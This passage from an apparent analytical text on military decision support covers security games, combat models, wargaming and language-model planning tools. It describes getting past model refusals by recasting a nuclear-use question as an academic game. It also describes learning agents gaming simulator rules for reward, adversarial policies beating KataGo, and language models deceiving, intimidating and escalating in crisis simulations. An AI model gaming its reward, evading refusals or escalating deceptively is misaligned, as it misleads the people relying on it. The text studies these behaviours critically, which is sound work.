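In the road example, the convoy chooses first and cannot change its choice, but often the defender can respond after an attack. Suppose an enemy can close either the road or the air route to the forward base. If the depot learns which route is closed before it loads, it can send everything by the open one and deliver 60 tonnes. If eight trucks and eight helicopters have already left, the base gets either 48 or 40 tonnes, depending on which route is closed.

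Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, build this order of moves into the model. The attacker picks the attack *x* that does the most damage, knowing that the defender will then run what remains, *y*, as cheaply as possible:

max over *x* of [ min over *y* of cost ]

Ordinary solvers cannot handle a maximization problem with a minimization problem inside it, but if the inner problem is a linear program, it can be rewritten using its multipliers. In the depot example, the multipliers 1 and 2 gave a bound of 88 tonnes, which was also the best plan's value. Replacing the defender's problem with the search for the best bound turns the inner minimization into a maximization, so the solver can treat the two levels as a single problem.

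A third level adds the choice of what to protect beforehand. At the depot, guarding only the road gains nothing, because the enemy closes the air route and the base still gets 60 tonnes. Guarding only the air route also gains nothing, but guarding both raises the delivery to 88 tonnes. A staff that ranked the routes by the value of guarding each alone would score both at zero. Brown and colleagues object to ranked lists of defended assets for a related reason. A town with one bomb-disposal truck would station it in the centre, but a town with two might choose two other sites.

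The test of the three-level model used an artificial power grid with 69 lines. The attackers could cut four lines and the defenders could protect eight.

| Defence | Cost of the worst attack, per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $915,000 |
| The four lines in the worst attack, then the best four others | $538,000 |
| The best eight lines | $421,000 |

The rule of thumb in the middle row costs 28 per cent more than the best defence, which covers only two of the four lines that attackers would cut on an undefended grid. The other two are no longer part of the worst attack once the defenders protect the right lines elsewhere. Grid operators routinely check that they could still supply every customer after losing any single component, but they learn little from this about the effect of four losses that an attacker has chosen to combine. In 2006 the team could solve the three-level problem only for grids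 of modest size.

The model assumes that attackers understand the system perfectly. Brown and colleagues call this assumption strong but prudent, since a less capable attacker can do no more harm. The assumption also leaves out the value of secrecy, which can be seen in their model of border patrols near Yuma, Arizona. When an infiltrator could see and avoid all the patrols, checkpoints and sensors and the helicopter, the chance of detection was 0.11. One hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks raised it to 0.6. Brown and colleagues put little trust in the absolute figures but find the comparison plausible. They also expect infiltrators to learn about the hidden measures eventually, which would then be worth no more than visible ones.

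Deception can hide a defence, and it may also draw an attack onto a well-protected target by making that target look weak, much as a decoy missile draws interceptors.

### Random patrols in Boston

Randomising keeps some of the benefit of secrecy after the opponent has learned the pattern. In a *security game*, the defender commits to a probability for each possible patrol. The attacker watches for a while, then picks a target. The route game is a small example. The best-documented military use is PROTECT, which has scheduled US Coast Guard patrols in Boston harbour since April 2011.

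An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, describe how it works:

1. Risk analysts give each target a value, based on economic damage and loss of life.
2. The software groups nearby targets into nine patrol areas and lists the patrols that a boat could complete in the time allowed. A patrol can pass an area briefly or spend longer there, which gives a better chance of stopping an attack.
3. For each target, it calculates the defender's expected result, *qR* + (1 − *q*)*P*, where *q* is the chance that the patrols stop an attack, *R* is the reward if they do and *P* is the (negative) result if they do not. With *q* = 0.5, *R* = 150 and *P* = −50, the result is 50.
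4. It finds the best probability for each patrol, then draws a schedule and random starting times.

PROTECT assumes that attackers make mistakes, whereas earlier systems at airports assumed that they always pick the best target. It sets the probability of choosing target *i* proportional to e^(λ*U*ᵢ), where *U*ᵢ is what the attacker expects to gain there. An attacker who expects to gain one unit more from target A than from target B chooses A 62 per cent of the time if λ is 0.5, and 98 per cent if it is 4. Coast Guard experts accepted a range of λ about that wide, and the designers chose 1.5.

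In simulations, this plan beat one designed for a perfect attacker across the whole range. It was also less sensitive to crews missing patrols. A plan against a perfect attacker leaves several targets equally attractive, so almost any slip exposes one of them. However, the simulated attackers followed the same formula that the plan assumed. The formula had done well in laboratory games with human players, but nobody knows whether it describes how terrorists behave.

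### The evidence on deterrence

The Coast Guard compared PROTECT with the schedules that its own staff had drawn up in Boston before. The old schedules had a visible weekly pattern, with many patrols on one day and few on another, and the most valuable areas got more visits on some days than on others. Under PROTECT the quiet day disappeared and valuable areas had steady coverage all week. This is good evidence that the software produced the schedules it was meant to produce. (The published charts hide the actual counts, and the Coast Guard had redrawn the patrol areas in between.)

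The evidence about attackers is weaker. A Coast Guard team that plays the part of terrorists judged that deterrence had improved, but An and colleagues give no figures. The same team had also given boat crews better guidance on how to patrol, so it was partly assessing its own work, and the effect of the guidance can't be separated from that of the schedule. Without extra boats, crews also began to report illicit activity, of which there had been no documented reports before. This suggests that they noticed more, but it doesn't show that they deterred anyone, since successful deterrence would eventually make such reports rarer.

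Counting attacks also would not show whether the new schedule reduces the risk. Suppose that without it a port would suffer one attack every 50 years on average. The port would then have about a 90 per cent chance of going five years without an attack. If the schedule halved the risk, that chance would rise to 95 per cent, a difference too small to detect from one port's record. A deterred attacker might also have gone to another port, which would improve Boston's record without making the country safer.

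The Coast Guard judged the system a success, and four of the eight people who wrote the 2012 account worked for the Coast Guard. By 2016 the service was also using PROTECT in New York, Los Angeles and Houston, according to Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016). The same researchers adapted the software to search for illegal fishing in the Gulf of Mexico. That would be a better test, because fishing boats break the rules often enough for violations to be counted, and the Coast Guard could assign random and ordinary schedules to different weeks and compare how many violators it caught.

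Random schedules also look wrong to the people who carry them out. One Boston user noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days, and asked whether the program was broken. But 60 random draws from 24 possible hours leave about two hours unused on average. An officer who fills such gaps by hand reintroduces a pattern that an opponent could learn.

### Learned policies and opponents trained against them

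A solver can handle two routes or nine patrol areas. Larger games need reinforcement learning, usually through self-play, in which a program plays millions of games against itself and shifts towards the moves that win. Stratego is a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces, and strong play involves a lot of randomising. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stratego program that cost a few thousand dollars to train. It played Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player, and won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt.

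*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a similar result in a strategy game where players see only the ground near their own territory and often feint. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

These are hard tests, but a computer can search for weaknesses far longer than a person can. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and training them took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The same opponents lose to human amateurs. They beat KataGo by exploiting situations that it misjudges and that self-play never forced it to learn.

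*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: adding examples of the known weakness to the training data, alternating nine rounds of attack and defence, and using a different type of neural network.

| Defence | Wins for a newly trained opponent |
|---|---|
| Examples of the weakness | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% |
| Different type of network | 78% |

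The first two figures are for a moderate amount of search by the defending program. With more search, the opponent in the second row won only 4 per cent of games, but another opponent still won 42 per cent at a much deeper setting. The defences made a successful attack harder but did not rule it out. Defending against a fixed opponent was easy, so a test against last year's opponents can give false reassurance.

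In a fighting game, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training against a varied population of opponents generally made programs harder to exploit, but every program eventually lost more than half its games to an opponent trained specifically to beat it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) found that such opponents gained less and less from a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker as it trained longer through self-play, though they still gained something. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained six defended programs and tested them against 432 attackers. The attackers that did best against one defence often failed against another, so a buyer who tests a program against a single standard set of attackers will probably overestimate its strength.

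How far this applies to war depends largely on the enemy's access to the program. The Go opponents trained against a frozen copy and could consult it as often as they liked. An enemy facing a dispatch rule sees only a few of its decisions, mixed in with the other events of a battle. If the enemy captures the software or buys the same product, it can practise in private. Human experts also learned to beat the Go programs unaided once the weakness was known, so a single discovery can spread to people without computing power. Tseng and colleagues suggest programs that keep updating while opponents study them, which would at least make a stolen copy outdated.

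### The enemy's list of options

Every method here starts from a list of what the enemy can do. PROTECT assumes that an attacker picks one target, the grid model allows four cut lines, and robust optimisation allows Γ attacks. A longer list makes the plan safer but less efficient on quiet days, and a commander who loses two hours a day for months without seeing an attack will be tempted to go back to the valley road.

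If the list of enemy options is too short, the careful plan can do worse than the naive one. In the route game, suppose the enemy finds enough people to ambush both routes at once. The random rule then loses 13.3 on average, while always taking route 1 loses 10. Brown and colleagues recommend solving such models for several levels of enemy strength. In this game, the random rule is better as long as the chance of a double ambush is below one half. The commander's intelligence staff has to estimate that chance, but an enemy that can ambush both routes has an incentive to show itself on only one.

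## Combat simulations and wargames as a source of advice

The route game took as given the losses an ambush would cause on each route. A staff can rarely look these figures up, because the fight has not happened yet, so it often gets them from a combat simulation. A wargame is a related tool in which people make the decisions and an umpire, a rulebook or a simulation determines the results. The US Naval War College combined the two in Global 21, the largest wargame in its history. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk report in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* that more than 700 people took part over nine days of 20 hours each, and that computer models helped determine combat outcomes.

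A combat simulation computes an outcome for a plan by repeating a short cycle. The program moves each unit as the plan directs, checks which units can detect each other, calculates the losses from any shooting, subtracts them and moves the clock forward. Some programs track every missile, while others treat a whole division as a single number. In either case, the outcome depends heavily on how the program calculates losses.

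### Lanchester's square law

The best-known formula for losses dates from the First World War, when the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and a Russian, M. Osipov, worked it out independently. Many of the US Army's simulations still used modified versions of it in 2017. Suppose that two forces, A and B, fight in the open and every fighter can aim at any opponent. Each side then loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of opponents shooting at it:

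- d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*
- d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Here *a* is the number of opponents that one fighter in A puts out of action per minute, and *b* is the same figure for B. Multiplying the first equation by *aA* and the second by *bB* makes their right-hand sides equal, so *aA*² and *bB*² fall at the same rate. Their difference, *aA*² − *bB*², is therefore constant throughout the battle.

Under Lanchester's square law, if the fighters on both sides are equally good, the difference between the squares of the two sides' numbers stays constant during a battle. If 100 fighters meet 80, this difference is 100² − 80² = 3,600, so when the smaller side has nobody left, the larger side has √3,600 = 60 survivors. The formula can also compare plans. If the 80 arrive in two groups of 40, one after the other, the larger side has about 82 survivors instead of 60, because it outnumbers each group by much more.

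The forecast changes quickly when the fighters are not equally good.

| Effectiveness of each fighter on the smaller side (larger side = 1) | Winner | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Larger side | 60 |
| 1.25 | Larger side | 45 |
| 1.5 | Larger side | 20 |
| 1.6 | Smaller side | 12 |
| 2.0 | Smaller side | 37 |

A side with 80 fighters beats a side with 100 if each of its fighters is more than (100/80)², or about 1.56, times as effective as an opponent. An analyst who knows only that this relative effectiveness is between 1.25 and 2 cannot predict the winner, however detailed the rest of the simulation is. A range that wide would not be unusual, since training, morale, terrain and surprise all affect relative effectiveness.

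The square law also assumes aimed fire. Artillery that shells an area without seeing its targets hits more of them when more are there, so each side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's. Under this linear law, *aA* − *bB* stays constant. The 100 fighters then beat the 80 with only 20 survivors, and the smaller side needs to be only 1.25 times as effective to win.

### Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and Kursk

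In 1954 the analyst J. H. Engel tested the square law on the battle of Iwo Jima, where about 73,000 Americans landed in 1945 on an island held by about 21,500 Japanese. The equations closely matched the American strength on each day if each defender was assumed to be about five times as effective as each attacker. But Engel chose that figure to make the equations fit. He also had no daily record of Japanese losses, and knew only the number of defenders at the start and that almost none were left at the end.

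A planner who used the law before the landing would have correctly predicted the winner, because each defender would have had to be more than 11 times as effective as an attacker to hold the island. American casualties were much harder to predict. Assuming all the attackers landed at once, the law gives about 3,200 casualties if defenders and attackers were equally effective and about 18,000 if defenders were five times as effective, compared with roughly 20,000 in Engel's data.

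Iwo Jima suited the test unusually well because the defenders had no reinforcements and nowhere to retreat. Larger land battles gave less clear results. Jerome Bracken found in 1995 that something close to the linear law best fitted the first ten days of the German offensive in the Ardennes in December 1944. In 1998 Ronald Fricker extended the analysis to the whole campaign, added air attacks and concluded that neither law fitted. In 2004 Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes examined daily figures from both the Ardennes and the 1943 battle of Kursk and found that many versions of the equations fitted about equally well, but none very well. This explained why earlier studies of one battle had reached different answers.

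If several laws can match a past battle about equally well, a forecaster cannot tell from the record of that battle which to use for the next one, where their forecasts may differ widely. This is a worse problem for the forecaster than finding out that one law is wrong.

### Can a doubtful model still compare options?

In *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991), Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal of the research organisation RAND argued that the Pentagon took far too little interest in whether the content of its combat models was true. At the time, the Pentagon was becoming increasingly dependent on these models and was working hard to connect them to one another.

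Defenders of combat models often argue that a model can help to choose between options without predicting the battle. James Hodges of RAND discussed this kind of use in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (1991). For example, if a model is known to overstate a weapon's effectiveness and the weapon still does badly in it, the weapon is probably poor.

An analyst can sometimes tell which of two options is better without knowing how effective the fighters are to begin with. Suppose a side with 80 fighters can either add 20 more or train the ones it has to be 1.3 times as effective. Under Lanchester's square law, a side's strength is the effectiveness of its fighters times the square of their number. Reinforcement gives 100² = 10,000 and training gives 1.3 × 80² = 8,320, both multiplied by the fighters' initial effectiveness. Reinforcement is therefore better whatever that initial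 effectiveness is.

The linear law reverses the answer, because reinforcement gives 100 and training gives 1.3 × 80 = 104. The comparison therefore works without knowing how good the fighters are, but not without knowing which law applies, and Lucas and Turkes found that the battle records do not settle that. A careful staff would run the comparison under both laws and tell the commander that the choice depends on whether the two sides can see what they are shooting at. A commander may be able to judge that better than an analyst can. (Formal accreditation, in which an official accepts a model for a stated use, is a separate matter.)

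### Learning inside a simulator

Reinforcement learning can use a simulator to search for better plans, as in the helicopter and drone studies. *Contested logistics simulation output analysis with approximate dynamic programming* (Powers and O'Flynn, 2022) shows how to add such a search to an existing simulation.

In their invented scenario, an air supply base has to keep moving to avoid ballistic missiles while it supplies a unit further forward. There are 19 possible sites, seven combinations of aircraft, ships and trucks for the move, and seven combinations of drones, ships and trucks for the deliveries, which makes 931 options for each decision. The simulation narrowed the possible destinations to four, leaving 196 options. A program then learned which to choose by Q-learning, which keeps a score, *Q*, for each action in each situation and corrects it after every trial:

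new *Q* = old *Q* + α × (reward + γ × best *Q* in the next situation − old *Q*)

Powers and O'Flynn set α to 0.1 and γ to 0.5. If an action's score is 10, its reward in one trial is 8 and the best score in the next situation is 12, the estimate from that trial is 8 + 0.5 × 12 = 14. The program moves the old score a tenth of the way from 10 to 14, which gives 10.4. With γ at 0.5, a reward three moves ahead counts for only an eighth of its value, which is a short horizon for a base that the enemy may hunt for weeks.

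Powers and O'Flynn recommend testing the learned rule in the simulation. Such a test will show whether the program has learned properly, but not whether the simulated missiles behave like real ones.

Learning may take millions of trials, and a detailed simulation can take minutes or hours to run each one. Analysts can instead train a neural network on several thousand finished runs and use it to predict the result of a new plan in milliseconds. A search that relies on these predictions is subject to the optimiser's curse, meaning that it tends to select plans whose results the network overestimates. Rerunning the selected plans in the full simulation will expose these errors, because the network was trained to approximate that simulation. Analysts usually have no equivalent way to check the full simulation itself.

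### Winning by exploiting the rules

In a well-known early case, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a national hobby wargame tournament in 1981 in which players designed fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget. His program, Eurisko, had helped to design a fleet of mostly slow, heavily armed ships. The other players thought it looked absurd, but it won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko's new fleet won again, partly by destroying its own damaged ships so that they would not slow the rest. The program had found the best fleet for the game's rules, but its success was not evidence that a navy should build or fight that way.

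A military simulator can contain similar gaps. Suppose gunners watch a 400-metre stretch of open ground continuously, but the program checks whether they see anything only once every 10 seconds. A drone flying at 50 metres a second crosses in 8 seconds. If it sets off at a random moment, a check catches it four times in five. An agent that tries thousands of departure times will learn to send the drone just after a check, and its success rate will rise from 20 to 100 per cent. This trick earns the same reward as a good tactic, so training does not separate the two.

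An analyst can look for such tricks by changing details that should not matter. If the drone's success rate collapses when the program checks every second, the tactic depended on the simulator's clock. Programmers who know about a flaw can remove the action that exploits it. This is usually safer than penalizing the action, because the agent will still take it if the reward for winning outweighs the penalty. Experienced officers can also watch the winning runs, but they may reject a good tactic because it is unfamiliar, as the other players in 1981 probably would have.

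### The German fleet study

The argument for using machine learning to train simulated opponents is that people tend to script enemies who are easy to beat. In Millennium Challenge, a $250 million American exercise in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and won major victories in the opening hours with unorthodox tactics. The organisers then restarted the exercise and restricted what he could do. GhostPlay, a project of the German armed forces, uses learning agents on both sides instead of a scripted enemy. Whenever one side finds a tactic that works, the other trains against it. Janes reports that the project began in 2021 by simulating combat on land and in the air.

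*Are You REDy?*, an article about the project, describes a study of drone swarms attacking the Gepard, an anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis. A swarm that flew low and slowly against an automated Gepard succeeded in 4 missions out of 10. When the drones also learned to divide the work, the swarm succeeded in 8 out of 10. Against a manually operated gun, this coordination cut the number of drones needed from about seven to four. The study ran about 1.8 million scenarios in roughly three and a half weeks.

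According to the article, the coordinated tactic appeared in the simulator two years before anyone saw it on the battlefield in Ukraine. A correct forecast is stronger evidence than a formula fitted afterwards, as Engel's was, but the forecast's weight depends on how many other tactics the simulator produced that never appeared in any war. In another learned tactic, small drones leave a tall radar to heavier missiles, which clear the way for them. The article calls this tactic most interesting but says it is too early to tell whether it would succeed in combat.

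GhostPlay@Sea applies the method to fleets. hartpunkt's *Forschungsprojekt GhostPlay zeigt Vorteile bei KI-gestützter Taktikentwicklung* (2026) reports that the German company 21strategies presented the results in Berlin that November with Helmut Schmidt University and several arms companies. Monroy's *First test* (2026) describes more than 5,000 simulations in which the partners combined uncrewed boats, reconnaissance drones and attack drones with crewed systems, and varied their equipment and weapons. The main findings, according to Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026), were that the results depended less on the number or quality of individual craft than on how well their capabilities worked together, and that tactics from language models usually lost to tactics from specialised agents.

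The language models' defeat is unsurprising if the specialised agents had trained in the simulator used for the contest. Reinforcement learning fits agents' tactics closely to one set of rules, including quirks they can exploit, while a language model relies mostly on general knowledge from text. To judge the size of the gap, a buyer would need to know which language models took part, how much they could practise and how often they lost. A more demanding test would use a simulator that neither kind of player had seen. The specialised agents might lose part of their lead there, and a real sea battle would differ from their training at least as much as the new simulator would.

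An earlier naval study from the project, *Thinking before sinking* (Borchert, Brandlhuber and Dzaack, 2025), shows how much a lesson can depend on the scenario. In its scenario, a frigate escorts a tanker past fast attack craft, and an AI agent controls each vessel. According to Monroy, the defending side often failed when it only defended, and an early, coordinated attack drastically raised its success rate.

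In *Thinking Before Sinking*, a review of the study, Livsey (2025) found several problems with the scenario. The frigate had a gun and a few short-range weapons but apparently no missiles. One attacking craft had missiles with a 150-mile range, yet it came close enough for the frigate's short-range guns to destroy it. Firing first also gave an advantage in the simulation, while its political consequences were unclear.

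These problems weaken the lesson that attacking is worthwhile. A frigate without long-range weapons can gain by attacking only if the enemy comes within reach, and a competent enemy would have fired from far away. The agents on both sides improved by practising against each other, but that does not guarantee that either became good. Livsey thought most of the runs would have earned a student warfare officer a firm fail. The review nonetheless praises the team for making the agents good enough to compare with people, and for starting with a fairly coarse simulation to avoid tactics that work only because of its details.

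There is still little evidence from outside the simulator. Monroy reports a first test off the coast of Denmark, but it is unclear which technology was involved. Germany and Ukraine have agreed to exchange defence data, which could help check the simulated weapons and tactics against real ones. But apparently none of the virtual battlefield data had reached Germany by November 2026.

### Language models in simulated crises

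A model of missiles and radars cannot predict how a government will respond to a missile strike. Wargames use people to play out that response. It is hard to gather enough experts to play the same crisis a hundred times, but a language model can do so overnight. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre has tried language models as umpires, as assistants to players and as players in charge of whole factions, according to its *From Strategy to Code*.

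Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran one of the first large experiments, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Eight copies of the same model ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days and chose from a list of actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers gave each action a score:

| Type of action | Escalation score |
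|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| No change | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

All five models tested, which are now obsolete, tended to escalate, sometimes in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. Nuclear attacks were rare. The scores depend on a judgement about how to weight different actions, with one nuclear attack counting as much as 15 acts of posturing. A crisis with a lot of posturing and no deaths can therefore score the same as a nuclear strike, so readers need to see the actions as well as the total.

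Rivera's experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have escalated less. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with teams drawn from 107 national security experts. Both faced the same fictional crisis, in which an American carrier group meets many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The broad pattern of responses was similar, but individual choices differed considerably, and the models could be more aggressive. When a model simulated the discussion within a team, the simulated players agreed far too easily. Describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the result. This is a serious defect because much of a wargame's value comes from bringing together people with different outlooks.

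Newer models play with far more sophistication. Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested several, including GPT-5.2, for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Two models led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both announced what they intended to do and then acted, not always as announced. They could also remember when the enemy had shocked them earlier. Payne writes in King's College London's *shall we play a game* that the models tried to deceive and intimidate, and produced about 760,000 words of reasoning.

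These games ranked actions on a scale where the use of tactical nuclear weapons started at 450 and a full strategic exchange was 1,000, the maximum. All the models made nuclear threats, but they differed greatly in how readily they carried them out, and full-scale nuclear war was rare. Readers could therefore easily mistake the Live Science headline *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* for a forecast of all-out war.

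Both of GPT-5.2's games that reached 1,000, or all-out war, did so partly by chance. The model had chosen 950, a final nuclear warning, in one game and 725, an expanded nuclear campaign, in the other. A random element in the game then raised both to 1,000. An analyst who recorded only how each game ended would wrongly conclude that the model had chosen all-out war, although its choice of 725 was still alarming.

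No model in Payne's games offered even a symbolic concession when it was losing. The paper suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they reason as if any concession would ruin their reputation. The rules may matter too, since GPT-5.2 was much more restrained in open-ended games than in games with a deadline. Unlike a real leader, a player who knows which turn is the last need not worry about what comes after it.

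### Finding the cause of the escalation

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (War on the Rocks, 2026), League and Dawson describe a game in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate. The models may have learned it from what people have written about war or from later training, or the instructions or the game itself may encourage it. They also point out that wargames often have few runs and too few controls, and that games give human players a strong bias towards action too.

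One way to narrow down the cause is to change a single thing at a time. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) did this with language. Two fictional countries compete for a resource called oranium, and each picks a level of pressure from 0 to 10 in every round. The experiment fixed the first nine rounds in advance and asked nine models to decide only the tenth and last, giving them the same crisis in different languages. Since the history was identical, an earlier choice could not explain a difference in the answers. (The rest of the title is the advice to try asking in Japanese.)

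This design isolates the effect of language well, but its results are a poor guide to how often a model would recommend a launch in a real crisis. Only one country in the game has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins with no possibility of retaliation, so a model may launch simply because the rules reward it. Several models also refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use, so the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game, and all nine models then took part. A staff officer who asks for advice in a real crisis might therefore get a refusal instead of a recommendation to launch.

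Any such result also needs a baseline. Levels 6 to 10 in the oranium game are military or nuclear, so a player who picked a level at random would choose one of them 45 per cent of the time. A model that did so in half its games would hardly differ from random choice, while a figure of 90 per cent would need an explanation. Human players with the same instructions and menu would be a better comparison, because they would show how much of the escalation comes from the game.

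Other work covers a wider range of decisions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) measures whether models respect the legal limits on targets and how much civilian harm they accept, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds scenarios on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. These tests can compare models and reveal conduct that a commander would not want. They cannot show that a model that passes will give good advice, because declining to escalate is sometimes a mistake too.

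A language model may be more useful for playing the enemy in a wargame than for giving advice. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a game in which 15 NATO attachés and officers faced a Russia run by ChatGPT. A Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard under naval escort, and the players had five turns, covering about a day, to decide what this meant. Experts judged whether Russia's moves were plausible. Plausibility is a reasonable standard for training, which aims to make officers think, but a weaker one for forecasting, because real governments sometimes do what experts consider implausible. In early 2022, for example, many experts thought a full-scale invasion of Ukraine was implausible.

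Replaying past crises is a flawed test of language models because their training data includes how those crises ended. A model that handles the Cuban missile crisis well may only be reproducing what was in that data. Researchers can change the names and details, but a model may still recognise the story. They can also use crises that began after the model's training data ended, but there are few of those, and each provides only one real outcome for comparison.

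## Language models and other software that draft courses of action

Language models can respond to crises that other people design for wargames, and they can also draft a staff's own plans. The language model can either write the plan itself, as an order for each unit, or translate the mission into an optimisation model for a solver. *ConstraintBench* (2026) tests the first approach. It requires language models to produce decisions, whereas most earlier tests required them to write solver code.

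A language model that writes a plan directly can allocate more fuel than the depot has, because nothing forces it to check the total. If the model instead translates the problem for a solver, the solver's plan cannot exceed the supply as long as the fuel constraint is included. The serious errors in this second design are therefore mostly in the translation.

### From an order to an optimisation model

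Suppose the depot's commander adds a sentence to the order: no more than six helicopters can land at the forward base before nightfall. The software then works in five steps:

1. The language model lists the decisions (truck runs *x* and flights *y*), the objective (tonnes delivered) and the constraints.
2. It writes the list as mathematics. The objective and the limits on fuel and crew-hours are the same as before, and the new sentence becomes *y* ≤ 6.
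3. It writes a short program that passes the model to a solver, and runs it.
4. If the program crashes, the language model reads the error message, corrects the code and tries again.
5. It reports the solver's plan in plain language.

The best plan is now nine truck runs and six flights, which deliver 81 tonnes. But the language model may leave out one of the three constraints in the second step.

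| Constraint left out | Truck runs | Flights | Tonnes promised | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 6 | 81 | The plan works |
| Landing limit | 8 | 8 | 88 | Two flights cannot land, and the base gets 76 tonnes |
| Crew-hours | 40 | 0 | 200 | The plan needs 80 crew-hours and the depot has 24 |
| Fuel | 9 | 6 | 81 | The plan works today |

If the model omits the landing limit, the solver returns the original plan of eight runs and eight flights and proves it optimal for a problem without that limit. The base then gets 5 tonnes less than it would have under the correct model's plan.

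Leaving out a constraint never lowers the solver's best value, because every plan that was possible before is still possible. If a staff has the software translate the order into a model five times and picks the version with the highest predicted tonnage, it will therefore tend to pick one that is missing a constraint.

The missing crew limit is the least dangerous of the three errors, since any logistics officer would question 40 truck runs before nightfall. The missing fuel limit is the hardest to notice because today's answer is right, but the plan will need more fuel than the depot has on the first day that stocks fall below 3,300 litres. A simple test is to rerun the model with the fuel set to zero. It should send nothing, but it still sends nine trucks and six helicopters.

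*Opt-Verifier* (2026) describes a common error in optimisation models written by language models, which it checks on small versions of the problem. In one problem, the task is to choose which warehouses to open and which customers each one supplies. The language model includes each warehouse's capacity but does not link it to the decision to open the warehouse, so the solver supplies customers from closed warehouses. An army choosing sites for field depots could get the same result. In a case from *VeriSimpl* (2026), the language model left the cost of raw materials out of the objective, so the solver maximised the wrong profit.

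*OptArgus* (2026) classifies such errors into many types, including missing rules that a business takes for granted and confusion between how much of a resource there is and when it is available. Both errors are probably easy to make with military orders. Orders seldom include pilots' need for sleep, because every reader knows about it, and a squadron with eight aircraft may not have all eight available at 6 a.m.

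### How often the translation is right

Researchers usually test translation on written problems with known answers. They run the language model's code and compare the solver's final value with the correct one. The depot model without a fuel limit would pass this test because it gives the correct value, 81 tonnes.

Two studies from autumn 2026 compare a single attempt with methods that let the software revise its work. *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 versions of the Qwen language model on 2,634 problems from nine benchmarks. In the study's fuller method, the model runs its code, reads the result and can change the code. It also keeps a list of the known numbers, decisions, objective and constraints, which it can revise.

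Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 Nano on seven benchmarks in *SemOPT*. They trained a second language model to distinguish correct programs from plausible wrong ones, partly by planting errors in correct programs. If the first attempt scores low with this model, the software searches for a better one and can revise the overall approach, not just the equations.

| Study | Benchmark | Single attempt | With revision or search |
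|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues (9-billion-parameter Qwen) | NL4Opt, simple problems | 72% | 93% |
| | IndustryOR, industrial problems | 28% | 47% |
| | OptMATH, harder problems | 11% | 34% |
| Zhou and colleagues | NL4Opt | 65% | 88% |
| | IndustryOR | 48% | 64% |
| | ComplexOR, complex problems | 44% | 67% |

The best average across all nine benchmarks was 73 per cent, from a Qwen model three times as large. All these models are small, and stronger ones would presumably do better. Some of the errors may come from the benchmarks themselves, since *ConstraintBench* mentions reports of poor data in IndustryOR and OptMATH. Zhou and colleagues also give a higher figure of 72 per cent for ComplexOR, but it counts a problem as solved if any of several attempts is right, and a staff that doesn't know the answer cannot tell which attempt to use.

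Zhou and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. A syntactic error makes the program crash or leaves the solver with no feasible plan. A semantic error produces code that runs but solves the wrong problem, like the depot model without its landing limit. Semantic errors were more common on IndustryOR. When the language model reviewed its own work three times, it corrected 66.7 per cent of the syntactic errors but only 21.4 per cent of the semantic ones, as one would expect, since a missing constraint doesn't produce an error message the way a crash does.

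Automatic checks help with some of these. With a large Mistral model from 2024, the check in *VeriSimpl* confirmed about 28 per cent of answers on average across four benchmarks, and about 84 per cent of those were right. A staff that relied on this check would still have had to review most answers by hand.

*ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test that leaves more of the work to the software. It ran 14 combinations of language model and agent software on 107 tasks, each with a written brief and several data files. The software had to work out the problem, write and run the code, and submit a plan. A hidden program then checked the plan against every operational rule and scored it zero if it broke any. The best combination passed 38 tasks, including 7 of the 34 hard ones.

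To pass, a plan also had to come close to a reference solution in quality, so some of the failures were workable plans that a commander might have accepted. But missed operational rules were among the main causes of failure, and those errors matter most here. Extra guidance on operations research made plans for hard tasks feasible more often but did not reliably raise the pass rate. The tests included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Stronger models have come out since June 2026, so the best agents would probably pass more tasks now.

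### Plans that the language model writes itself

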